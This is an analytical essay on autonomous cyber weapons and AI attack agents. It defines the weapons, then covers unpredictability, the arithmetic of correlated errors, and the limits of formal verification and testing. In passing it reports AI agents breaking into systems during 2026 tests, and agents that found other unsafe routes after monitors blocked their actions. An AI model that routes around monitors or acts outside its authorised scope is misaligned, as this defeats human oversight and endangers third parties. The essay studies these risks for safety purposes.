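# The Unpredictability of Autonomous Cyber Weapons

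## What an autonomous cyber weapon is

An autonomous cyber weapon is attack software that selects its targets, or its actions against them, after launch and without a person approving each one. Computer scientists, lawyers and military researchers have warned since at least 2012 that such software may cause harm that neither its designers nor its commanders intended. For most of that time the obvious examples were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. AI agents are now examples too, and in 2026 several broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Whether the warning is sound depends partly on which software counts as an autonomous cyber weapon, and people who write about these weapons define the term quite differently.

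### Weapons made of software

A cyber weapon is software made or used to damage, disrupt or take over computer systems for a military or similar state purpose. Some cyber weapons erase data or lock people out of their machines. Others disrupt equipment that computers control. Undark's 2018 article *Forget Killer Robots* gives the example of hackers with suspected ties to Russia who shut down parts of Ukraine's power grid. The definition includes purpose because the code alone rarely shows whether a program is a weapon. For example, a network's security staff and its attackers can use the same program to scan it for weak points.

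Lawyers disagree about whether software can be a weapon. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre, note that even Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, counts as a weapon only under some definitions. They prefer the wider term "autonomous cyber capability", which covers any defensive or offensive cyber tool that works without real-time human control. The choice of term matters because the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyberspace systems, as Haataja (2024) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, and diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons in one forum and cyber operations in another.

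### Where the operator stands

Engineers call a system autonomous in a task to the degree that it performs the task without a person instructing it along the way. A thermostat has a little autonomy, and so does a land mine. Tim McFarland, a legal researcher who wrote the chapter on the concept in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, argues that autonomy is a form of control in which people determine beforehand what the software does.

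McFarland gives the example of a weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database. If a system on the network matches the description, the weapon damages it; otherwise it keeps searching. The developers chose the targets in the sense that they wrote the description, although to an onlooker the program seems to choose them. But the description doesn't identify specific machines, so the developers may have little idea which computers will match it when the weapon is used.

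A human operator can approve a weapon's actions, supervise them, or be absent. Under approval, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to authorise it, which soldiers call having a human "in the loop". Under supervision, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the robotic machine guns that Undark describes. The operator is absent when nobody is watching or nobody has a working connection through which to intervene. The operator's role can differ between tasks, so the same weapon might search for targets with nobody watching but need a person's confirmation before it attacks one.

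Supervision is harder to define. Cyber defences may have to respond within milliseconds, and a person needs far longer than that to notice a mistake, let alone correct it. A system is effectively unsupervised if its supervisor cannot stop it in time.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

A popular scheme sorts machines into automatic, automated and autonomous, in order of increasing sophistication. McFarland rejects it, arguing that there is no threshold between the categories, only different degrees of self-management, but concedes that people tend to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems whose exact steps they cannot foresee. In the next chapter of the same volume, the computer scientist Tanel Tammet objects that people cannot foresee the exact steps of almost any substantial software, because nearly all of it contains bugs and nobody knows in advance what data it will receive. Tammet's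 objection is a good one, and it is a reason to define autonomy by the operator's position instead. An investigator can usually find out whether a person approved an action, but it is much harder to establish what that person could have foreseen.

Software is autonomous if it can act without a person's approval, whether or not it uses AI to work out what to do. A simple worm follows a few fixed rules, yet it spreads without anyone's approval. Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory told Undark that much existing malware is "quite autonomous, although not quite intelligent". Software can also use AI without being autonomous. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, often a large language model, to plan and carry out a multi-step task with software tools. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) gives scheduling meetings and booking tickets as everyday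 uses. An agent that has to wait for a person's consent before every command may be very capable and still have no autonomy to attack.

AI changes how much the operator leaves undecided. A simple worm's programmer wrote every branch it can take, while an AI agent's operator may have written only one sentence stating a goal. Programs that adjust their own rules as they run fall between these two. McFarland observes that the rules such a program is following at a given moment may be ones that no person wrote or even knows.

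### Three definitions

McFarland's definition is the broadest of the three that matter most here. Under it, a system is autonomous if it can behave as its operator wants, or reach goals the operator gave it earlier, without continuing to receive outside instructions. The goal still comes from a person, but the definition sets no minimum level of sophistication and doesn't mention harm or purpose. It therefore suits a lawyer who wants to overlook nothing, but does little to distinguish a weapon from an office firewall. McFarland accepts that regulators will care mainly about more autonomous systems.

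Building on McFarland, Haataja defines autonomous software as software that acts within an environment toward a predetermined goal "without direct or real-time human control". This includes both code that follows fixed instructions and code that learns. Some AI researchers would disagree, because they call an agent autonomous only to the extent that it learns from its surroundings instead of relying on its designer's knowledge. Haataja justifies the wider usage on the grounds that the law is mainly concerned with effects, which can be the same whichever method a program uses. The definition covers firewalls as well as Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA by repairing its own flaws and exploiting its rivals' without human help. It is unclear whether the definition covers supervised software, since a person with a stop button arguably has real-time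 control.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives a much stricter definition. The weapon must operate under a state's authorisation, select its targets from a target set and choose its actions against them, all "without real-time human approval of the individual engagement". This excludes attacks by criminals, such as the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline company, and operations in which people directed the individual actions, such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

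The strictness is useful, but Nayak and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They count Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that held access to American infrastructure for at least five years, partly on the grounds that no operator could review a target set continuously for so long. Long access to a network is not evidence that software chose what to do there. Their definition also requires a weapon to choose both its targets and its actions, so it could exclude a weapon that chooses only one. A sounder definition would keep their requirement of a state purpose, follow Haataja in applying regardless of technique, and require a weapon to choose its targets, its actions, or both. It would also include supervised weapons, because a person who can stop an action has not necessarily approved it.

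### Four borderline cases

A military hacker who asks an AI assistant how to get into a system, reads the answer and types the commands is not using an autonomous cyber weapon. However much of the thinking the assistant does, a person authorises each step. If the hacker lets the same assistant run a series of commands unreviewed, that part of the operation is autonomous, and the hacker is at best a supervisor. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers found AI in use to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

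A worm with a fixed target list is an autonomous cyber weapon, though of a low degree. People decide whom to harm before launch, and the list limits where the worm does its intended damage. But to reach a listed machine, the worm may have to copy itself onto many unlisted ones that no person picked. If the operator sent the same code directly to each listed address, with one set action and no spreading, the software would have nothing to select, and "automated" would be the better word.

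A defensive agent that deletes intruders' code on its own network is an autonomous cyber capability but not a weapon, because its purpose is to keep computers working and it acts only on machines that its owner controls. Nayak and colleagues, however, treat a hypothetical defender of roughly this kind as meeting their definition. Kott thought that the Pentagon's restrictions on autonomous weapons probably should apply to defensive software if an error could have threatening consequences. That is a fair argument for regulating the defender as strictly as a weapon, but it doesn't require classifying the defender as one. The agent does become a weapon if it follows the intruder back to the intruder's own network and damages systems there. Haataja finds that these automatic "hack-backs" raise harder legal problems than planned attacks, because the software itself would have to make complex judgements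 of fact and law.

The clearest example is an AI agent told only to disable a named facility. A human chose the facility, but the agent has to work out which systems inside it to attack, by what means, and through whose networks to reach them. A strict reading of Nayak and colleagues' definition might exclude this case, because the agent is given a single target rather than choosing from several. That would be odd, because the operator specifies less about how to carry out the attack here than in any of the other three cases.

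### Why militaries want it

The most detailed public statement of the military case for autonomy concerns defence. A NATO research group, which began work in 2016, designed a software agent to protect the computers aboard military vehicles, ships and drones. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) assume that enemy malware has already entered one of these platforms. In peacetime, sensors would report to a central site where specialists decide what to do. In battle, the platform may be unable to contact them because the enemy is jamming the radio or the crew is keeping silent to avoid detection. The crew will seldom have the skill or time to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew. The defensive software therefore has to be on board already and able to act alone.

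In an imagined attack, infected maintenance equipment passes malware to the system that manages a vehicle. The malware scans the vehicle's network for the system that handles battle information. A defensive agent detects the scan and alerts the agents on the other systems. When the malware alters a file and then tries to move into the radio, the radio's agent, already alerted, blocks changes to the settings. The agents isolate their systems from one another, start repairs and alert the maintenance team.

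The design allows the agent to delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, under rules of engagement, and to copy itself only in exceptional circumstances and only to friendly machines. A human controller must be able to observe and redirect it, though Kott and colleagues admit that broken communications will often make this impossible. They also admit that the agent could disable the computer it is meant to protect or delete important data, but argue that one must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy will cause if the agent does nothing. That argument is persuasive for a vehicle under fire and would be much less so for a hospital's network, but they propose the agent for military use only.

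Scale and speed strengthen the case for autonomy. Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, considered it reasonable to expect a million connected devices per square kilometre in a future city battle, with few soldiers free to watch them, but conceded that the AI of 2018 could not do the job. In 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that an AI agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). He also warned that an army that used AI only to augment its people would fall further behind (Axios, 2026, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*).

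Much of this also applies to attack. An enemy's most valuable systems may have no connection to the outside world, in which case an attacker cannot steer a weapon once it is inside. Where a live link does exist, defenders may detect it. But unlike the NATO agent, which works on computers that its owner has inspected and can repair, an attacking agent works on other people's computers.

Liivoja and Väljataga are less worried about offensive tools than this might suggest, because such tools are generally made for a single operation, and lawyers and planners can study the intended effects in some detail beforehand. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2021, but it fits a worm written for one industrial plant better than it fits a general-purpose agent with a goal and a set of tools.

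States mostly keep secret how far they have gone in using AI agents for attack. Australia's signals intelligence agency has a programme to deliver AI-supported offensive capabilities, according to Haataja. US Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, and its AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Eubank said in October 2026 that Army Cyber Command used AI both to attack and to defend networks, but that a human was still in the loop for all of this work and a board was deciding which tasks agents might later do unsupervised. Documents that Biddle obtained that month show the Army seeking agents mainly for offensive missions, under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE. None of these accounts describes an attack in which a state let an AI agent choose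 its own targets, but states have used worms that find their own way to a target since at least Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010.

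## What it means to call such a weapon unpredictable

A weapon is unpredictable if the people who launch it cannot foresee, within useful limits, what it will do or what effects will follow. The definition needs the words "within useful limits" because nobody can foresee everything about any weapon. An artillery officer doesn't know where each fragment of a shell will land, but does know roughly how far fragments fly. Likewise, a commander who sends an AI agent to disable a facility doesn't need to know every command it will run, but does need to know which systems the agent will touch and how badly it could damage them.

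Demands for predictable weapons often leave these limits unstated. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker at the Red Cross conference asked what "predictability" requires and doubted that focusing on it would prevent awful outcomes. This objection is fair when the term is left undefined, but it is weaker against a specific demand, such as requiring the operator to know before launch how likely the weapon is to leave its scope. The scope is the set of systems and actions the operator has authorised.

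### Behaviour and effects

The operator of an autonomous cyber weapon may be unable to predict what the software will do. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses this sense of the word, measuring an AI system's predictability by how well people can say beforehand how it will behave. The operator may also be unable to predict the effects of the software's actions, because nobody has fully mapped the networks in which it acts.

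An autonomous cyber weapon can have predictable effects even when its behaviour is unpredictable. Suppose a saboteur loads an AI agent onto the computer that runs an enemy radar, with instructions to disable the radar. The computer has no network connection and does nothing else. Nobody can predict whether the agent will delete files, change settings or do something stranger, but the commander knows before launch that the worst result is the loss of the radar.

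Suppose a ten-line program shuts down one particular server at midnight. Any programmer can read it and say exactly what it will do. But the attackers don't know that the server also handles logins for a hospital, and when it shuts down, the doctors can't open their patients' records. The attackers didn't foresee this because they didn't know enough about the network, and a better program would not have helped.

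Testing the software can help an operator predict what the weapon will do, though only up to a point, but only intelligence about the target can help predict the effects. When the weapon is an AI agent that moves through foreign networks, the operator will usually be unsure of both, because the agent's route determines whose machines are at risk.

### Unreliable, opaque, broken, captured or misused

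A weapon is unreliable if it often fails at its task. Unreliability differs from unpredictability because, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, failure can itself be predictable. If planners know that a weapon never works against one version of an operating system, they don't use it there. An agent that always disables its target, but goes through a different set of third parties' networks each time, is reliable and unpredictable.

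*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference. The paper scores an agent's consistency over several runs of the same task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Because the score records only whether the agent finished the task, an agent that reaches the same result by a different route each time also scores 1. The paper therefore separately compares the agent's actions across runs.

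Opacity, the lack of an explanation for what a system does, is different from unpredictability. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes a predictable system, which does what people expect, from an understandable one, which acts for intelligible reasons. A simple worm can be fully understandable and still spread to places its author never imagined, while an AI model whose inner workings nobody understands can answer a question the same way every time. Explanations also tend to come after the fact. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

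Opacity still weakens the grounds for prediction. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later reach a disastrous answer by the same logic. This matters more when the system has authority to attack, because the operator then has no chance to reject its output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a person does have that chance when an opaque system only gives advice.

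Malfunction is harder to distinguish from unpredictability, because official usage groups it with other problems. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adopts the US Defense Department's definition of a weapon's "failure", which includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, enemy cyber attacks and unanticipated situations. A definition this broad is useful for investigating accidents, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. In the narrower sense, software malfunctions when it departs from its design. Engineers can know in advance that a malfunction will occur, and when. A weapon can also do something nobody expected while working exactly as designed. For example, an agent told to disable a factory might attack the company that supplies its electricity.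 Taddeo and colleagues call such outcomes "formally correct (but unwanted)", and argue that they could occur even in a system with no errors in its design or development.

An enemy may also capture a weapon by taking control of it or feeding it false information. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes a form of capture that depends on the weapon being predictable, in which the enemy learns how it reacts and uses this to trick it. So operators want a weapon that they can predict but the enemy can't, which is much harder to build than one that anybody can predict.

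Deliberate misuse does not surprise the person responsible. If a commander orders an attack on a hospital and the software carries it out, the weapon has done what the commander expected, and making it more predictable would only have made it more useful for the crime.

### Good averages and single launches

Scharre thinks it is a mistake to call complex autonomous systems "unpredictable" without qualification, because their behaviour may be predictable and safe under most conditions. But nobody can check every condition, so operators don't know exactly where the safe conditions end. This seems right, and it explains how a weapon with an excellent record can still do something terrible.

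A system's average performance does not show when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One performs worse on more winding roads and another in thicker fog, so a passenger who knows the road or the weather can judge fairly well whether to get in. For two of the others, no simple rule based on bends and fog predicts the bad trips, and there may be no pattern at all. An insurer covering thousands of trips might be indifferent between the six systems, but a passenger would not be. A commander who launches a weapon once is in the passenger's position.

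Real AI agents can behave differently even when they repeat the same task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 AI models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research and simulated customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of reaching a solution. None of the tasks was an attack, but if that explanation is correct, it applies to attacks too, since a more capable agent would also have more ways to break into a network.

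Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Reach and impact

How much a surprise matters depends on what the weapon can touch. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, report on a workshop of the NATO group that designed the defensive agent for military vehicles. In a chapter on preventing "killer robots", Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner describe the risk from an agent in terms of its reach and its impact. Impact is the unintended harm that the affected systems can cause, and reach is how far that harm can extend. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

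risk = reach × impact

They add that an agent's reach should never exceed what its mission needs.

Blowers, Harney and Wehner compare an agent that runs a single device with no network connection with a "bot" that attacks or defends computers across a network. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the isolated agent controls one dangerous machine whose misuse would cause 1,000 units of harm. Its risk is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000. If the bot can reach 50,000 office computers and do one unit of harm to each, its risk is 50,000 × 1 = 50,000. The bot is more dangerous even though it does little harm to any one computer.

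However, the isolated agent's reach of one is an assumption. Blowers, Harney and Wehner cite Stuxnet, which spread beyond the one system its makers built it to target. If the isolated agent's code could travel to 99 other similar machines, perhaps on a technician's laptop, its risk would rise to 100,000, twice that of the bot. The bot's reach is uncertain from the start, since it may extend to every device on the network and to other networks.

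Multiplication is crude because it treats every system within reach as equally important. A better calculation would add up the harm system by system, so that a hospital's server counts for more than a printer. How long a weapon can search also matters. Scharre compares an anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar chosen by its operator with the Harpy, a drone that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. The same targeting fault would be more dangerous in the Harpy, even with an identical warhead, because it has more time to find something it shouldn't hit.

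Reach and impact measure something close to what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it. They also leave out how likely it is that anything will go wrong, which is part of risk in the ordinary sense.

### Many small chances

Suppose that each action an agent takes has a chance p of leaving its scope, and that the actions are independent, so that one straying makes it no more or less likely that another will. The chance that a single action stays in scope is 1 − p. The chance that all of n actions stay in scope is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one leaves scope is therefore

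1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one stray action is about 9.5% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. Even an error rate that sounds very low therefore makes a stray action almost certain over a long enough operation. To keep the chance below 1% over 10,000 actions, the designers would have to reduce p to about one in a million.

Most stray actions would probably be harmless, such as briefly inspecting the wrong machine. But software can take many actions before anyone notices the first mistake. Vignard observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) that automated cyber defences had already outpaced human control.

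In practice some actions are much riskier than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which each input to a model has its own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Researchers have found that much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities of causing failure. Suppose 990 of 1,000 actions are perfectly safe and the other ten each have a 10% chance of leaving scope. The average risk per action is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one stray action is 65%, slightly higher than the 63% if every action carried a 0.1% risk. But the operator is in a far better position if they can identify those ten actions and insist on approving them.

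### When errors are shared

The assumption that errors are independent is often false. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a block of addresses belongs to its target will make the same mistake at every address in the block.

In the extreme case all of an agent's actions depend on one judgement, which has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Either every action stays in scope or every action leaves it. Each action taken singly still has a 0.1% chance of straying, but the overall picture is very different:

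| Number of actions | Chance of at least one stray action, if independent | Chance of at least one stray action, if all share one error | Average number of stray actions, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 10 |

When actions share an error, failures are rarer but much larger. Suppose each action has a probability p of 0.1% of going astray. If errors are independent, an operation of 10,000 actions will typically produce about ten scattered strays. If all the actions share the same error, 999 operations in 1,000 will produce none and the remaining one will produce 10,000. A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when errors are shared. With independent errors, 10,000 actions without a stray would be strong evidence that p is well below 0.1%, but with a shared error, a run that long would almost certainly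 be clean even if p were 0.1%.

Copies of a weapon can all fail at once because they share the same flaws. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line on the way to a Pacific deployment, the computers on all of them shut down. Eight human navigators would be very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Scharre argues that differences between people protect armies against mass failure, and that militaries must therefore consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do if they failed together. An enemy who discovers a shared flaw could also choose when the weapons fail.

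Copies can share a flaw even when each one behaves sensibly. Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagine network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly rises. That is a reasonable precaution for one gateway, but if all of them do it in an emergency, the network slows down just when people need it most.

One possible remedy is to use several different agents and act only on what most of them agree on. The report by Kott, Thomas and colleagues suggests a majority vote among three. This works to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, but AI models seem to make similar ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More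 accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Voting can even do harm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but correct models were sometimes outvoted. Exam questions are very different from cyber attacks, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Still, a vote among agents would mainly catch mistakes that one agent makes alone, not the shared mistakes that could send a whole set of weapons out of scope together.

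## The argument that designers cannot keep these weapons to their intent

On 7 June 2012 the Estonian computer scientist Enn Tyugu told the annual conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (NATO CCD COE) that intelligent cyber weapons might soon be hard to control. Tyugu also thought it "practically impossible" for users to verify the weapons' safety by formal methods (mathematical proof). AFP reported a further warning that programs built to counter malware such as Stuxnet might start conflicts by themselves (*Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'*, 2012).

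*Command and Control of Cyber Weapons* (Tyugu, 2012), the paper behind the speech, describes military control as a loop. A commander gives orders, the orders produce behaviour, the behaviour has effects, and the commander receives reports of those effects. With an intelligent weapon, much of this loop runs inside the software. The commander states a general goal and gives a few initial commands, and the weapon works out its specific goals and detailed plan.

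Tyugu saw that a weapon could depart from its designers' intent by misinterpreting its commands, misunderstanding its situation or setting the wrong priorities, for example by treating a false alarm as urgent. A year later, *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (Tyugu, 2013) named only the first two. The shorter list omits little, since treating a false alarm as urgent is itself a misreading of the situation.

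The 2012 paper also contains a story, set in 2030 and 2045, in which defensive agents acquire goals of their own and begin a conflict. Tyugu called the story extreme, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Tyugu also saw no sign that software would learn to understand the world in general in the foreseeable future. AI agents built on language models have made that forecast out of date. If Tyugu was right that software becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent, the warning is more pressing now than in 2012.

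Others soon extended the argument. Alessandro Guarino, in NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings*, pointed out that an agent's creators might not know beforehand which technique it would use or even which system it would attack. Caton (2013), in *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations*, added that such software acts faster than people can perceive. Caitríona Heinl, in NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, collected the proposed safeguards and found large gaps in policy. Vignard, writing for UNIDIR in 2017, applied the worry to neural networks and to weapons that keep learning after launch.

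Together they support an argument with five premises:

1. A weapon that is out of contact must interpret its orders and its surroundings for itself.
2. It can get either interpretation wrong.
3. Neither proof nor testing can exclude such errors before launch.
4. After launch, the operator may not notice an error or may be unable to stop it.
5. Military and civilian networks are joined, so errors can travel from one to the other.

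### Interpreting without help

An order such as "disable the fuel depot" leaves the weapon to choose which computers to attack and how. If the operator has no link to the weapon, the software has to make these choices using whatever it can observe. Guarino explains that this is difficult because an agent observes only a tiny part of the networks around it, those networks change while it works, and their defenders are trying to defeat it.

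Designers could try to do the interpreting in advance. Guarino thought precise targeting "should not be difficult" for software, because designers can confine a weapon to certain network addresses or give it a technical profile of its target. Stuxnet worked from a fixed profile. It had no internal map of its network and learned nothing, so Guarino did not consider it a true autonomous agent. Tyugu had counted it as two agents, one that delivered the attack and one that carried it out.

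Even a weapon like Stuxnet has to compare what it finds with the profile, but a good profile leaves little room for error. The objection therefore holds for a narrow weapon whose designers know the target well. It is much weaker for AI agents, which appeal to attackers partly because they require less knowledge of the target. Guarino expected an agent to need far less information before launch than a conventional cyber weapon, since it would gather its own. Designers can't write a precise profile of a system they are relying on the weapon to discover. Guarino also foresaw that commanders would be tempted to give agents some freedom to attack targets of opportunity.

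### Misread orders and misread surroundings

Suppose a commander orders the agent to disable the depot's backup system, meaning the standby pumps. The agent would misread the order if it erased the depot's backup data instead. It would misread the situation if it understood that it should attack the pumps, but shut down a controller of the right make that was running a hospital's generator.

Tyugu expected misread orders to be the more common error but also, in principle, the easier one to avoid. Engineers can keep the command language simple and verify the protocol that carries it. An optimist could add that AI models now handle ordinary language far better than 2012 software did, so both kinds of error should become rarer as models improve.

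They probably will, but neither remedy goes far enough. A simple command language works for "stop" or "report", but it cannot express everything a commander would want an agent to consider when disabling a depot. An agent that understands every word of the order must still guess at what the commander left out, such as whether it may cut the power to the whole street. An agent skilled with language can also act on a false picture of its surroundings, as the break-ins during tests in 2026 showed.

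An enemy can also deliberately give a weapon a false picture of its surroundings. Tyugu mentions the theory that Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone by feeding it false GPS data. If so, the drone could have followed its orders perfectly and still been captured. Vignard describes how someone can alter an image of a stop sign so that a neural network mistakes it for a different sign, though a person would notice no change. Heinl cites a related worry that an attacker's disguise could lead automatic retaliation software to strike an innocent party.

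To address misread situations, Tyugu proposed letting weapons operate only on platforms their designers know. This would prevent many technical mistakes, but a weapon may be unable to distinguish an army's computer from a clinic's if both run the same familiar operating system.

### What a proof can show

Formal verification is proof that a system satisfies a stated rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, define the task for AI agents. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and φ is a safety rule written in formal logic. The verifier has to establish that

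π ⊨ φ

which means that the plan satisfies the rule. In model checking, a common method, engineers build a simplified model of the system and a program examines every state that the model can reach. If some sequence of actions breaks the rule, the program produces that sequence as a counterexample. If none does, the rule holds everywhere in the model.

Tyugu claimed that designers could not verify that an agent would obey even strict constraints. That was too pessimistic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, describes a design in which the AI model only proposes actions and a small, predictable program decides which to carry out. Engineers don't have to understand the model, because they can assume it might propose anything and prove their result about the program alone. For example, if the program forwards a command only when its destination is on a list of permitted addresses, engineers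 can prove that no command will go directly from the weapon to an address off the list.

Any designer of such a weapon should want this guarantee, but it covers only addresses. The proof doesn't establish that every machine on the list is military, that an address which belonged to a radar yesterday still does today, or that no hospital depends on a listed server. A listed machine might also pass the damage on to an unlisted one. To prove that the weapon will cause no excessive civilian harm, engineers would need a model of how each possible command would affect civilians, and the attacker seldom knows enough about the enemy's networks to build one.

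Even a known network can have too many states to check one by one. If each of 50 machines can be working, disabled or under the attacker's control, the network has 3⁵⁰ possible states, or about 7 × 10²³, without counting files or users. Model checkers can often group states instead of listing them all, but *SoK* still names this "state explosion" as a main obstacle, along with randomness and the agent's incomplete view of its surroundings.

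Translating a rule from ordinary language into logic is another weak point. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, AI models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language. Translation should improve. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) found that GPT-5 could write almost perfect code for a model checker, although the task was simplified and it remained unclear whether GPT-5 had captured the intended meaning. But better translation won't supply missing facts about an enemy's network.

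Checking one action at a time can also miss harm that several actions cause together. Each command might be permissible while the whole series shuts down a city's water supply. An agent may also find another route when its first is blocked. In one study of agents carrying out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result comes from a single study. They found no system that formally guaranteed safety across an agent's whole task.

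### What clean tests can show

If designers can't prove that a weapon is safe, they can still test it. Let p be the unknown chance that the weapon makes a harmful error in one operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of N is again (1 − p)^N. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

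(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so Np ≈ 3. A clean record over N trials therefore shows that p is below about 3/N.

By a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, testers need about 300 trials without a failure to show an error rate below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the second number to about 47,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds on this rule to work out what safety tests of AI models can establish.

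Testing on this scale may be feasible for software. If one trial takes an hour, a hundred simulated networks running in parallel would get through 30,000 trials in under two weeks. Kaur argues that clean tests are good evidence about common harms, and that a well-designed attack on a system can reveal far more than a long list of routine prompts. Suppose a test would expose an unsafe system 90% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time. If the system passes once, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it could take about 4,400 routine prompts to learn as much about a rare harm. The figures are illustrative, but the point is sound and counts against Vignard's 2017 claim that nobody could test whether a system based on neural networks would perform as requested.

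Making the trials representative is harder, yet the 3/N rule applies only if testers draw their trials from the same range of conditions that the weapon will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI systems under realistic conditions, notes that existing test cases often don't match the expected conditions. A carmaker can record real roads, but an attacker's knowledge of an enemy's network is patchy and soon out of date, because administrators install updates and rearrange machines. Defenders may also change the network if they detect the weapon. Testing the weapon on a random sample of live enemy networks would itself be an attack.

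A small gap in the tests can make a weapon seem much more reliable than it is. Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials on practice networks, and its designers conclude that it errs less than once in 10,000 operations. But 5% of real operations involve an arrangement of machines that the practice networks lacked, and the weapon errs once in 50 of those. Its overall error rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the designers' limit. More trials on the same practice networks would make the designers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

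The trials may also share an error, as an agent's actions can. Thirty thousand runs on copies of one network may be poor evidence of how an agent will behave on any other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions, and that audits do not test these assumptions. The engineering standards that might help are also hard to apply. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation's software standard requires explicit operating conditions, but that even a basic measure like mean time between failures is still ill-defined for AI agents.

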